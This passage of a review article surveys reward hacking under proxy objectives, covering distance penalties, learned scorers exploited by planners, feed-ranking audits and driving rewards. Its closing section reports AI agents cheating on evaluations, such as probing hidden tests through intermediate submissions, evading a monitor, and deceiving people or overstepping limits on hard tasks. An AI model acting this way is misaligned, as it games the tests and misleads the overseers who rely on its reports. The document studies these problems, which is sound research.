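Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty on this distance in traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar management and the training of a language model from human feedback. The penalty limited reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions and ignores which states they lead to. A simulator makes it easy to estimate how often a policy visits each state. For a physical robot, the designers would have to run the new policy or rely on a model's predictions of which states it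 visits.

### When no penalty weight works

A closeness penalty can fail even when designers are free to choose any weight. In 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for weights that would prevent hacking without also preventing the best behavior. They used three policies in each of four gridworlds. The safe policy had learned in a version of the world without the hack, the hacking policy had learned from the proxy, and the best policy had learned from the true reward. The penalized score of each policy was

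proxy reward − λ · distance from the safe policy

where λ is the penalty weight. The best policy must beat the safe one, which pays no penalty, so λ must be small enough. It must also beat the hacking policy, so λ must be large enough. Suppose the safe, best and hacking policies earn proxy rewards of 2, 5 and 12, and the best policy is at distance 1. For it to beat the safe policy, λ must be below 3. If the hacking policy is at distance 5, λ must be above 7/4 for the best policy to beat it, so a weight of 2 works. If the hacking policy is at distance 2, λ must be above 7, and no weight works. The penalty can separate the two only if the hack's extra reward is small for the extra distance it requires.

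The researchers trained ten sets of policies for each gridworld and tried two ways of turning learned values into behavior. One spreads probability over all actions according to their values. The other takes the best action 95 percent of the time and a random one the other 5 percent. The table shows how often a suitable weight existed.

| Gridworld and its hack | Spread over actions, √χ² | Spread over actions, KL | Mostly best action, √χ² | Mostly best action, KL |
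|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving: press a button for reward while moving the box the wrong way | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor: take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering: use a bucket that makes all tomatoes look watered | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds: flip a switch that makes worthless rocks pay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

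No weight on the closeness penalty worked in Rocks and Diamonds. In the other worlds, whether any weight worked depended on how the agent chose actions, not only on the task. The test also ranks only three policies that were already trained. Training with the penalty might have found a fourth policy that was better than the safe one and did not hack. Laidlaw and colleagues aim to improve on the base policy, which is a weaker requirement than reaching the best policy. The table is therefore evidence that a closeness penalty can block the best behavior, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would produce a harmful policy.

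### Checking experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. It assumes that the agent has already learned a rough idea of the task from data without hacking. When the agent then has an experience whose reward differs noticeably from what it predicted, the program does the following:

1. Train one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it.
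2. Simulate both copies for n steps and score them with the *current* reward model, adding the current estimate of value at the end.
3. Keep the experience for training only if the first copy scores at least as high as the second.

Suppose a cart has learned to value real deliveries, then gets an unexpected reward for blocking the sensor. A copy of the cart trained on this experience starts heading for the sensor. The cart's earlier reward model gives this behavior less reward than delivering packages, so the program discards the experience.

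If the current estimate of a policy's return is always within ε of the true value, the check rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts every experience that would raise it by more than 2ε. In tests on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, agents using the method performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, while agents without it hacked the reward.

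The length n of the simulation matters, and here longer was better. With a much smaller n, the honest policy sometimes had to pass through several states with low reward before reaching a good one, while the hacking policy stayed where it was and scored higher. The check then let the hack through, and a longer simulation fixed this. A bound in the paper explains why:

error ≤ e·(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) + γ^n·v

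Here e is the largest error in the reward model and v is the largest error in the value estimate. With γ = 0.95, e = 0.01 and v = 1, the bound is 0.96 for n = 1 and about 0.37 for n = 30. In MONA a short horizon keeps the agent from finding a long hack, but in this case the agent is already considering the hack, and a short horizon keeps it from seeing the advantage of honest behavior.

Much of the protection came from the clean starting data. When the researchers froze the original reward model and dropped the check, the agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, the frozen model contained errors, and true performance collapsed without the check. For Tomato Watering, the researchers had to provide a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

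The clean data were also easy to obtain in these simulations. The researchers removed the hack from the gridworlds and let the agent practice, and for the robots they relied on random movements being unlikely to trigger it. Even so, the check became less reliable when the screen showed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change. If the original reward already favors the wrong behavior, that behavior passes the check. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collects boosts instead of following the track. A reward model that has learned to reward boosts would score this behavior highly.

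## Experiments with learned objectives

When researchers test written objectives, they usually add the loophole themselves. A scorer trained on human judgments contains errors that nobody designed, so an experiment can show whether a planner finds them. Bakshi and Bose tested this with a short-horizon planner, varying how much it searched and comparing learned scorers with the true reward.

### The planner and its scorers

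The planner draws 256 20-step proposals around the plan of a policy cloned from recorded behavior and averages them with MPPI weights. A small neural network scores every predicted step, and the planner adds no terminal value. Episodes last 200 steps for two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 150 steps for a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.

The scorers learn from comparisons between recorded clips. For each walking robot, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs. Their choices matched the true reward on 73 percent of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64 percent of the Hopper pairs. For the arm, a program that makes occasional mistakes supplied up to 2,000 comparisons per task and was right on 86 to 88 percent of them. Bakshi and Bose also compared several hundred arm clips themselves, viewing them side by side in random order, and could answer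 "can't tell". On 300 pairs of drawer clips, one of them gave that answer 55 times and matched the true reward on 97.6 percent of the rest.

### Harder search, lower return

Gentle search here means a temperature λ of 3, and hard search means 0.01. The table gives the average true return and the number of successful runs for each arm.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | True reward, hard search |
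|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

On HalfCheetah, searching harder raised the return from 884 to 980 with the true reward, but cut it from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer, well below the return of the cloned policy alone. The planner used the simulator as its model in both cases, so the difference comes from the scorer.

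The scorer trained on human drawer labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, correctly predicting 97 percent of the comparisons kept back from its training, but it produced the worst result. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at hard search, and again at every temperature of 0.1 or below. In one recorded run, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle.

Some of the loss comes from noise in the proposals. On HalfCheetah, a planner that weights all its proposals equally, and so does no search, earns only 233. Hard search earns 262, so searching helps slightly but not enough to make up for the noise. On the drawer task with human labels, equal weighting earns 852 and hard search earns 216, so the search itself causes the loss there.

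Harder search did not always lower the return. On the window task, it raised the return for every number of labels, from 295 with no search to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also raised the return on the drawer task, from 899 to 948. But even with 2,000 labels, it lowered the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

Hopper lost return even with the true reward, from 575 at gentle search to 396 at hard search, because its falls came too late for a 20-step score to include them. At hard search, return with the learned scorer was only 40 lower than with the true reward, which is within measurement noise, so most of Hopper's loss there comes from the short horizon. But Bakshi and Bose report that hard search with learned scorers still lost return at other horizons.

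### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

A held-out test uses pairs from the same recordings as the training pairs. For the arm, those recordings range from almost undisturbed to very noisy, so many of the pairs are easy to rank. The planner, however, has to rank 256 variations on a single plan, all starting from the same state.

A scorer's performance on labelled data can differ greatly from its performance on the planner's proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but the correlation between its scores and the true returns of the planner's proposals was only 0.07. If scores and returns are both normally distributed, it ordered about 52 percent of proposal pairs correctly. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward at each step was only 0.08 on its labelled data, but its correlation on the planner's proposals was 0.66, which under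 the same assumption puts about 73 percent of pairs in the right order.

Another weakness of the human labels was that 55 pairs were marked "can't tell". Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on the same 300 pairs, this time ordered by true return, and hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart, it never opened the drawer, although every remaining pair was in the right order. The planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so the scorer must rank close pairs correctly, and its accuracy on pairs that people can decide does not measure this.

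The failures took two forms. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate of the executed episode rose while the true return fell. The arm had moved its hand into a part of the workspace that the recordings never reached but the scorer rated highly. On the plate task, and with human labels, the scorer's estimate of the executed episode fell as well. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, where each new plan looks good when the planner picks it and worse once the planner has moved and planned again. They did not test this interpretation separately.

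They also broke each episode's loss into parts. On the drawer task, choosing among proposals lost 151 points over an episode with synthetic labels and 373 with human labels, while choosing with the true reward gained 632. On the plate task, the choices improved the true return over the next 20 steps, and the loss came later. A scorer can therefore rank plans usefully within the horizon and still lead the planner into states from which it does badly.

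### Return and distance from the reference policy

Search moves the planner away from its proposals' equal weights. Bakshi and Bose measure this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and find that on each task the gain over equal weighting roughly follows

gain = a·d − b·d²

The starting slope, a, depends on how well the scorer ranks the proposals. If a is negative, any search lowers the return, as on the drawer with 500 labels and on the plate task. If a is positive, the return rises until d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. On HalfCheetah the peak was near d = 1.2, so the gain should vanish at about 2.4. A planner with 256 proposals moves furthest when it puts all its weight on one of them, which gives d = √(log 256), or about 2.35. The curve therefore predicts almost no gain at the hardest search, in line with the measured 262 against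 233.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported an earlier example of this pattern in language models in 2023. They fitted curves to show how quality falls with the same distance when a model optimizes against a learned reward, either through training or by picking the best of several answers.

On the drawer task, the starting slope increased with the logarithm of the number of synthetic labels and became positive at around 1,200. On the plate task, it was still negative at 2,000 labels. The curves summarize the range of settings in the study and may not hold outside it.

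### Setting the temperature from 100 comparisons

The chi-squared bound leads to the rule λ√χ² = σ, where σ is the spread of the scorer's errors across the proposals. Nobody knows σ in practice. An obvious estimate is how much several scorers disagree, but scorers trained on the same labels share their mistakes, and in these tests their disagreement was too small by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose estimate σ from new comparisons instead:

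1. An evaluator ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals.
2. The program finds c, the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order.
3. It converts this share into a correlation, ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), which is exact for normally distributed scores.
4. At each control step, it sets σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the proposals' scores.
5. It then finds the λ that satisfies the rule. If ρ is zero or negative, it gives every proposal the same weight.

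The next table shows how much search the rule allows when scores are normally distributed.

| Pairs in the same order | ρ | σ ÷ spread of scores | Plans with zero weight | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.95 | 6% | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 35% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 80% | 2.7 |

Even with 90 percent agreement, the planner spreads its weight over the best fifth of the plans, so its √χ² is far below the value of about 16 it would have if it acted only on the single best plan.

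When the researchers gave the rule the true error spread, it lost no plan return at any of 2,042 test states. Standard hard search gained more than the rule on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of plan return. These worst states matter because a planner that replans at every step has many chances to reach one.

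The full-episode experiments used five controllers per task, each calibrated separately on the 100 pairs, ranked by the true reward. With synthetic labels, every controller succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks, keeping on average 94 percent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task and 86 percent on the plate task. With the human-label scorer, none of the five controllers searched, and the drawer opened in every run.

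By these figures, the calibrated planner did slightly worse on both tasks than the cloned policy would have done without planning. The rule prevented the collapse but did not make planning worthwhile. Of the tasks in the first table, only Hopper gave a gain over the cloned policy, 539 against 502. In the window task, where hard search helps, the rule was too cautious.

A real robot has no access to the true reward, so a person would have to rank the pairs. Bakshi and Bose tried this on the drawer. When the person who had labelled the scorer's training data also ranked the proposals, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the planner searched very little and opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

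The first calibration went wrong for two reasons. First, both people called about 70 percent of the pairs ties, and the pairs they could decide were the easy ones, on which the scorer agrees with them more often. Correcting for the share of ties brought the first person's calibration up to 10 successes in 10 runs. The second problem is harder to fix. When the evaluator and the scorer make the same mistake, their agreement looks like evidence that the scorer is good. Independent mistakes by the evaluator make the scorer look worse and the planner more cautious. Someone other than the labeller should therefore do the calibration.

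### Ensembles and better-placed labels

An ensemble is a group of scorers trained from different random starting points. A cautious ensemble scores each plan by the average of its members' scores minus their standard deviation, which penalizes plans on which the members disagree. The table compares this method with other remedies. The methods in the middle three rows use hard search, while the method in the last row sets its own temperature.

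| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Standard MPPI | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared weights on the ensemble's average | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble helped a great deal on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the arm was reaching unfamiliar states and the scorers gave them different scores. With human labels, the arm using the ensemble opened the drawer in one of ten runs. The scorers all made the same error, so differences between their scores did not reveal it.

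Labels on the planner's own behavior were more effective. On the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 recorded pairs, let the planner run with it, and spent the other 250 labels on clips from those runs. Hard search then averaged 834 instead of 504. With a cautious ensemble it averaged 975 and succeeded in all ten runs, about as well as with 2,000 labels on recorded clips and better than the cloned policy. The second set of labels covered the states that the planner was exploiting. But this result comes from one task with synthetic labels, and the method requires letting the planner misbehave before anyone can label its behavior, which is harmless in a simulator.

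All of these experiments are simulated, and most entries average 10 runs. The scorers are small networks, and two of the paper's authors provided all the human labels for the arm. The direction of the main effect is still convincing, because it appears with both crowd and synthetic labels and the large drops far exceed the noise. It also appeared with a scorer that works from camera images. On the drawer task, that scorer had a held-out accuracy of 0.87, but hard search with it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. The ranking of the remedies is less certain, since it changes from task to task.

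### Learned objectives with few parameters

Control engineers have had better results with much simpler learned objectives. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) simulated a controller that must bring three masses joined by springs to rest. The learned objective is a quadratic cost, a weighted sum of squares and products of the positions, velocities and forces, with only 24 adjustable numbers. A formula stood in for the human and chose between the two trajectories in each pair.

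In the first test, the formula was itself a quadratic cost, so the learned objective could match it exactly. After 1,000 comparisons, the controller's true cost was 1.3 percent higher than that of a controller with the right objective. It was 36 percent higher after 20 comparisons and 83 percent higher with random weights.

This controller performs well even though it finds the exact minimum of its objective, a more thorough optimization than any sampling planner achieves. A plausible reason is that a quadratic cost of this kind is lowest when the masses are at rest at the target, whatever the 24 numbers are, so training cannot produce a distant state that scores better than the goal. A neural network objective has no such restriction, but a quadratic cost can express only some preferences.

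The second test shows that drawback. Its formula ranked trajectories by how soon they settled and broke ties in favor of less force. No quadratic cost matches this ranking exactly. After 20 comparisons, the learned objective predicted 90.6 percent of new comparisons correctly, against 83.2 percent for random weights. Yet the masses took longer to settle, with a median of 16 steps instead of 10. When Krupa and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons, the median fell to 8. More comparisons therefore fixed the problem, but with only 20, better accuracy on comparisons again came with worse control.

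Choosing the comparisons well reduces the number needed. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) started with 20 labeled pairs and added 20 more, one at a time. One method picks pairs from a fixed pool, favoring pairs that the current objective scores almost equally and that differ from those already labeled. Another compares a trajectory from the latest controller with one from an earlier controller, so the labels apply to the controller's own behavior.

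With 40 pairs, both methods did about as well as training on 300 pairs. Over 200 starting positions, the simulated judge preferred the first method's controller to the 300-pair controller 101 times, and the second method's 98 times. However, after each new label the researchers trained two objectives and kept the one that settled faster in a test. That step uses the true measure of success, and with a real person as the judge, it would require more questions.

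### Choosing one action at a time

A scorer can also rank single actions instead of plans, which removes the planning horizon almost entirely. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It samples a few actions from OpenVLA, generates 16 variations on them, and executes the one that a learned verifier scores highest.

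On a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, OpenVLA alone succeeded in 35 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent when it used RoboMonkey's verifier and 30 percent with an earlier verifier, V-GPS. Each figure covers 40 trials, so V-GPS had only two fewer successes than OpenVLA alone, and RoboMonkey had ten more.

Bakshi and Bose tested the same kind of selection in simulation, with verifiers trained on far less data. With 500 synthetic comparisons, picking the best of 16 noisy actions scored 530 on the drawer, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every number of candidates they tried.

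Kwok's team trained its verifier on 20 million comparisons, and the source of those comparisons may matter as much as their number. For each recorded situation, a program sampled actions from a robot policy and ranked them by how close they were to the human demonstrator's action. The verifier therefore learned from the kind of actions it would later rank, an approach that Bakshi and Bose's results support. It was also trained to score similarity to an expert's action rather than to predict reward, so a high score cannot come from overrating a distant outcome. Kwok's team did not test these explanations against each other, but it did find that success in simulation rose from 37.5 to 46.3 percent as the number of comparisons grew.

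The same paper reports that sampling 10,000 actions and selecting among them with a perfect verifier cuts the average error of OpenVLA's actions by 59 percent. That is the most selection could achieve, and a learned verifier may fall well short of it with so many candidates.

### A learned cost against a written one

Sometimes a planner's written objective is its weak part, and a learned objective fixes the problem. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a planner that moves a dot through two rooms joined by a door. The planner's world model turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how actions change it. The planner searches with the cross-entropy method and looks 25 steps ahead. Its written objective is to minimize the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of a goal image.

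The planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away. The problem was the cost function rather than the predictions. The cost stopped rising once the dot was about 80 units from the goal and fell slightly beyond about 120, so moving further from a distant goal could improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot ended further from the goal than it began. Even 75 steps ahead, three times the planning horizon, the prediction error was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

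Singh then replaced the cost and left the world model unchanged. A small network learned to estimate how many steps apart two frames of a recording were, and the planner minimized that estimate. Success at 100 steps rose from 26 to 98 percent. Because the planner scores only the final predicted state, the network's output serves as a terminal value, which estimates how far the goal still is after the 25 planned steps. A short horizon was therefore enough.

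A simpler replacement, which reads the dot's position from the embedding and uses the straight-line distance to the goal, reached 88 percent. The learned cost was a worse measure of straight-line distance, but for points the same distance apart, it was about 24 percent higher when the wall lay between them. The goal takes longer to reach from the other side of the wall, and neither the written cost nor the straight-line cost accounts for this.

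The order reversed on a second version of the world model, the one released by its original developers. Planning with the written cost reached 14 percent of the distant goals, compared with 34 percent for the learned cost and 70 percent for the straight-line cost. The learned cost had trained on embeddings of real frames but had to score predicted embeddings during planning. This increased the error of its estimate by 3 percent on the first version, where the two kinds of embedding were nearly the same, and by 74 percent on the second. The 34 percent result is from after a correction in which the network also trained on predicted embeddings. Singh used one simple environment and one training run for each version, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. The cause of the reversal resembles the problem on the drawer, where the scorer also had to rank things unlike its training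 data.

### When the world model is at fault

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, also separates errors in predicting a future from errors in evaluating it. According to the review, when one network does both jobs, the shared data can make both fail together.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the predicted cost of every candidate plan is within g of its true cost, the chosen plan costs at most 2g more than the best one. This is because the planner can underestimate the cost of the chosen plan by up to g and overestimate the cost of the best plan by up to g. The argument doesn't depend on where the error comes from, so it covers a faulty scorer as well as a faulty model.

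The limit depends on the largest error among the candidates. A low average error on recorded data does not bound this largest error for a world model, just as it does not for a scorer. In experiments by You and colleagues, success rates differed by up to fourteen percentage points between training runs, and one-step prediction error did not explain the differences.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) isolated the model's contribution to the problem by applying the same cost to the model's predicted outcome and the simulator's actual outcome, so any difference between the two had to come from the model. The planner used a cross-entropy search, and its current plan was executed after every round. On a task with a wall and a door, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 percent after 30, while the predicted cost kept improving. By the end, the planner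 failed on 52 percent of the problems it had solved at some round.

Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. One of those six involved the two-room task that Singh used, which is consistent with Singh's view that the model was not the main limit there. The training data for the wall task recorded the dot's movements at half their real size, so the model underestimated how far each action would carry the dot, and the planner exploited this error by choosing oversized actions. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model, success rose to 82 percent.

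Tian and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't require retraining the world model. A small network takes two successive predicted states and infers what actions would lead from one to the other. The planner then penalizes any plan whose actions don't match. This raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 percent, compared with 61 percent for a penalty on disagreement among five models. The check gave no significant gain where the planner had lost few problems, and on one task success fell from 67 to 52 percent. They therefore recommend measuring how many solved problems a planner loses before adding the check.

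Such a check would not have prevented the failure on the drawer task, because the simulator's predicted states always matched the planned actions. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with a learned model, hard search with the true reward still earned a higher return on the drawer task than the cloned policy did (1,013 against 898). With the learned scorer, harder search again lowered the return, from 842 to 650.

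## Evidence from systems in use

Outsiders who study a social network or a commercial AI model can rarely change only its horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues did with MONA. They usually can't compute the true objective either, so they rely on surveys, accident statistics or reviews of what the system did. But they can find out whether faulty proxies cause problems in everyday use.

### Social media feeds

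A feed-ranking algorithm predicts how a user will respond to each candidate post, combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A ranker like this selects whatever a proxy scores highest, much as a planner with H = 1 would. It is not a planner in the full sense, because it does not compare sequences of posts or predict how its choices will change the user.

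Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two feeds helps separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' choices about whom to follow.

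The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the newest-first feed, in standard deviations of the newest-first ratings.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
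| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Most of these effects are modest. If the ratings were normally distributed with equal spread, a difference of 0.24 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was more hostile than one from the other feed 57 percent of the time. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so it increased engagement while showing users political tweets that they wanted less. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed over all tweets, so engagement was a tolerable proxy for their preferences in general but a poor one for political tweets.

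Whether this counts as misspecification depends on whose objective the reward is meant to represent. A company funded by advertising may want the extra time that users spend because of the ranking. The proxy is clearly faulty only if the designers also want to show people what they would choose on reflection.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Changing the proxy removed some faults but may have strengthened people's existing views. Because each feed drew on so few tweets, the test can't show what a platform could achieve by choosing from all its posts.

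A later audit points to the weights in the score as a possible cause. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared how each person ranked 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing each value. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was −0.15, although posts from accounts that people followed had a correlation of +0.30 with their values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

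People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the content they replied to matched much less well. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.27 and outranks a post with a 20 percent chance of a like, which scores 0.20. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call this misweighting. Epstein and colleagues suggest that it may also reinforce itself, since people who reply to posts they dislike will get more of them. They did not test this loop causally, and replies were only 6.8 percent of the engagements they recorded.

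*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) reported that tweets with no likes lost 88 percent of their visibility. The boost for the rest peaked at the fifth of twelve groups ordered by like rate, rather than rising steadily with popularity.

These audits are evidence against the claim that a short horizon is enough to make a system safe. An algorithm can put an angry post at the top of a feed without a multi-step strategy, because the post's predicted immediate engagement is high. If the suggested loop exists, many such choices could also change what people see over months, even if no algorithm planned the change. This would resemble the gradual depletion in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

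A ranking algorithm with H = 1 looks only one step ahead, but platforms also test different algorithms on groups of users and keep those that improve retention. The people who set the weights therefore select for results that take much longer to appear. Some of the harm may come from this slower selection and not from one-step ranking. MONA has the same weakness when an overseer bases approval on later outcomes.

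The audits also did not compare the ranker with one that plans several posts ahead. A longer horizon might lead a ranker to avoid posts that drive users away, or to encourage habits that keep them scrolling. Milli and colleagues measured reactions at a single point in time, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

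### Rewards for automated driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. The review is now dated and covers rewards in published research, not the objectives of planners in commercial vehicles. It is still useful because the researchers who wrote these rewards were trying to get them right.

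Knox and colleagues compared how driving rewards score a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine rewards, which date from 2017 to 2020, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favor leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 points per kilometer and subtracts 100 for a crash. On a 10-kilometer trip, finishing scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −50. Driving and staying parked have the same average score when the car crashes on two trips out of three, or once every 10 kilometers. To require a million kilometers per crash, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 100 points to 10 million.

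Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply. The researchers calculated the scores without discounting future rewards, although nearly all the papers used a discount in training.

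Shortening the horizon does not correct this kind of error. A planner that looks five seconds ahead at 15 meters per second considers 75 meters of road, worth 0.75 points in the example. It will accept a crash risk of up to 0.75 percent over that distance, which is again one crash every 10 kilometers. Both the progress and the crash fall inside the planning window, so their relative weight is the same at every horizon. A short horizon adds a separate danger if a crash becomes unavoidable before it enters the window.

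If the reward instead comes only on arrival, a planner with a short horizon predicts no reward for setting off. Knox and colleagues observe that delayed rewards of this kind tempt designers to reward behavior that usually goes with good driving, a practice known as reward shaping. They found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another encouraged staying in the center of the track, which its designers acknowledged made their car take worse lines through the course. Designers of short-horizon planners face the same temptation, because the destination is almost always beyond the planning horizon.

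The papers reported no blatantly catastrophic loopholes. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be because designers tuned their rewards by trial and error, as all eight teams that described their process had done. A designer who sees bad behavior changes the reward until the behavior disappears. The tuned reward suits one learning algorithm and one length of training, and more thorough optimization may expose faults that the tuning did not. This is a reasonable concern because, in experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, true reward sometimes collapsed as agents became more capable. The review examined the rewards but did not train any agents on them for longer.

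Self-driving cars on public roads are hard to judge too, because the available measures are proxies. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, which occurs when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse while preventing collisions.

### Language-model agents on long tasks

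Language-model agents can work toward a goal for hours, so they can use strategies that take a long time to produce results. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids.

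The model cheated so much that METR's main result, an estimate of the model's "time horizon", was nearly meaningless. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. (This is unrelated to the planning horizon H.) The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
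|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, but the gap between the first and last rows gives an idea of how far a test score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports the review did not change its conclusions.

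In one form of cheating, the model used an intermediate submission to learn about hidden tests. Such a submission earns nothing by itself and is useful only in a later step, so the cheating has the structure of a multi-step reward hack. This doesn't prove that long-horizon training produced the behavior. The model may have learned the separate steps elsewhere and combined them, and METR's test did not cover how the model was trained.

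The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers a set of cybersecurity tests in which an automated monitor looked for actions outside the rules. The monitor can miss cheating, so the measured rates are lower bounds. Those rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's simulations showed a different pattern, but they varied capability under a fixed proxy. AISI compared models that companies had trained in different ways, so the two results are compatible.

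METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents at several AI companies routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits when they faced hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power. The misconduct served the immediate task. Ending an agent's horizon when its task ends would therefore leave the incentive to cheat in place, because the agent benefits from cheating before the task is over.

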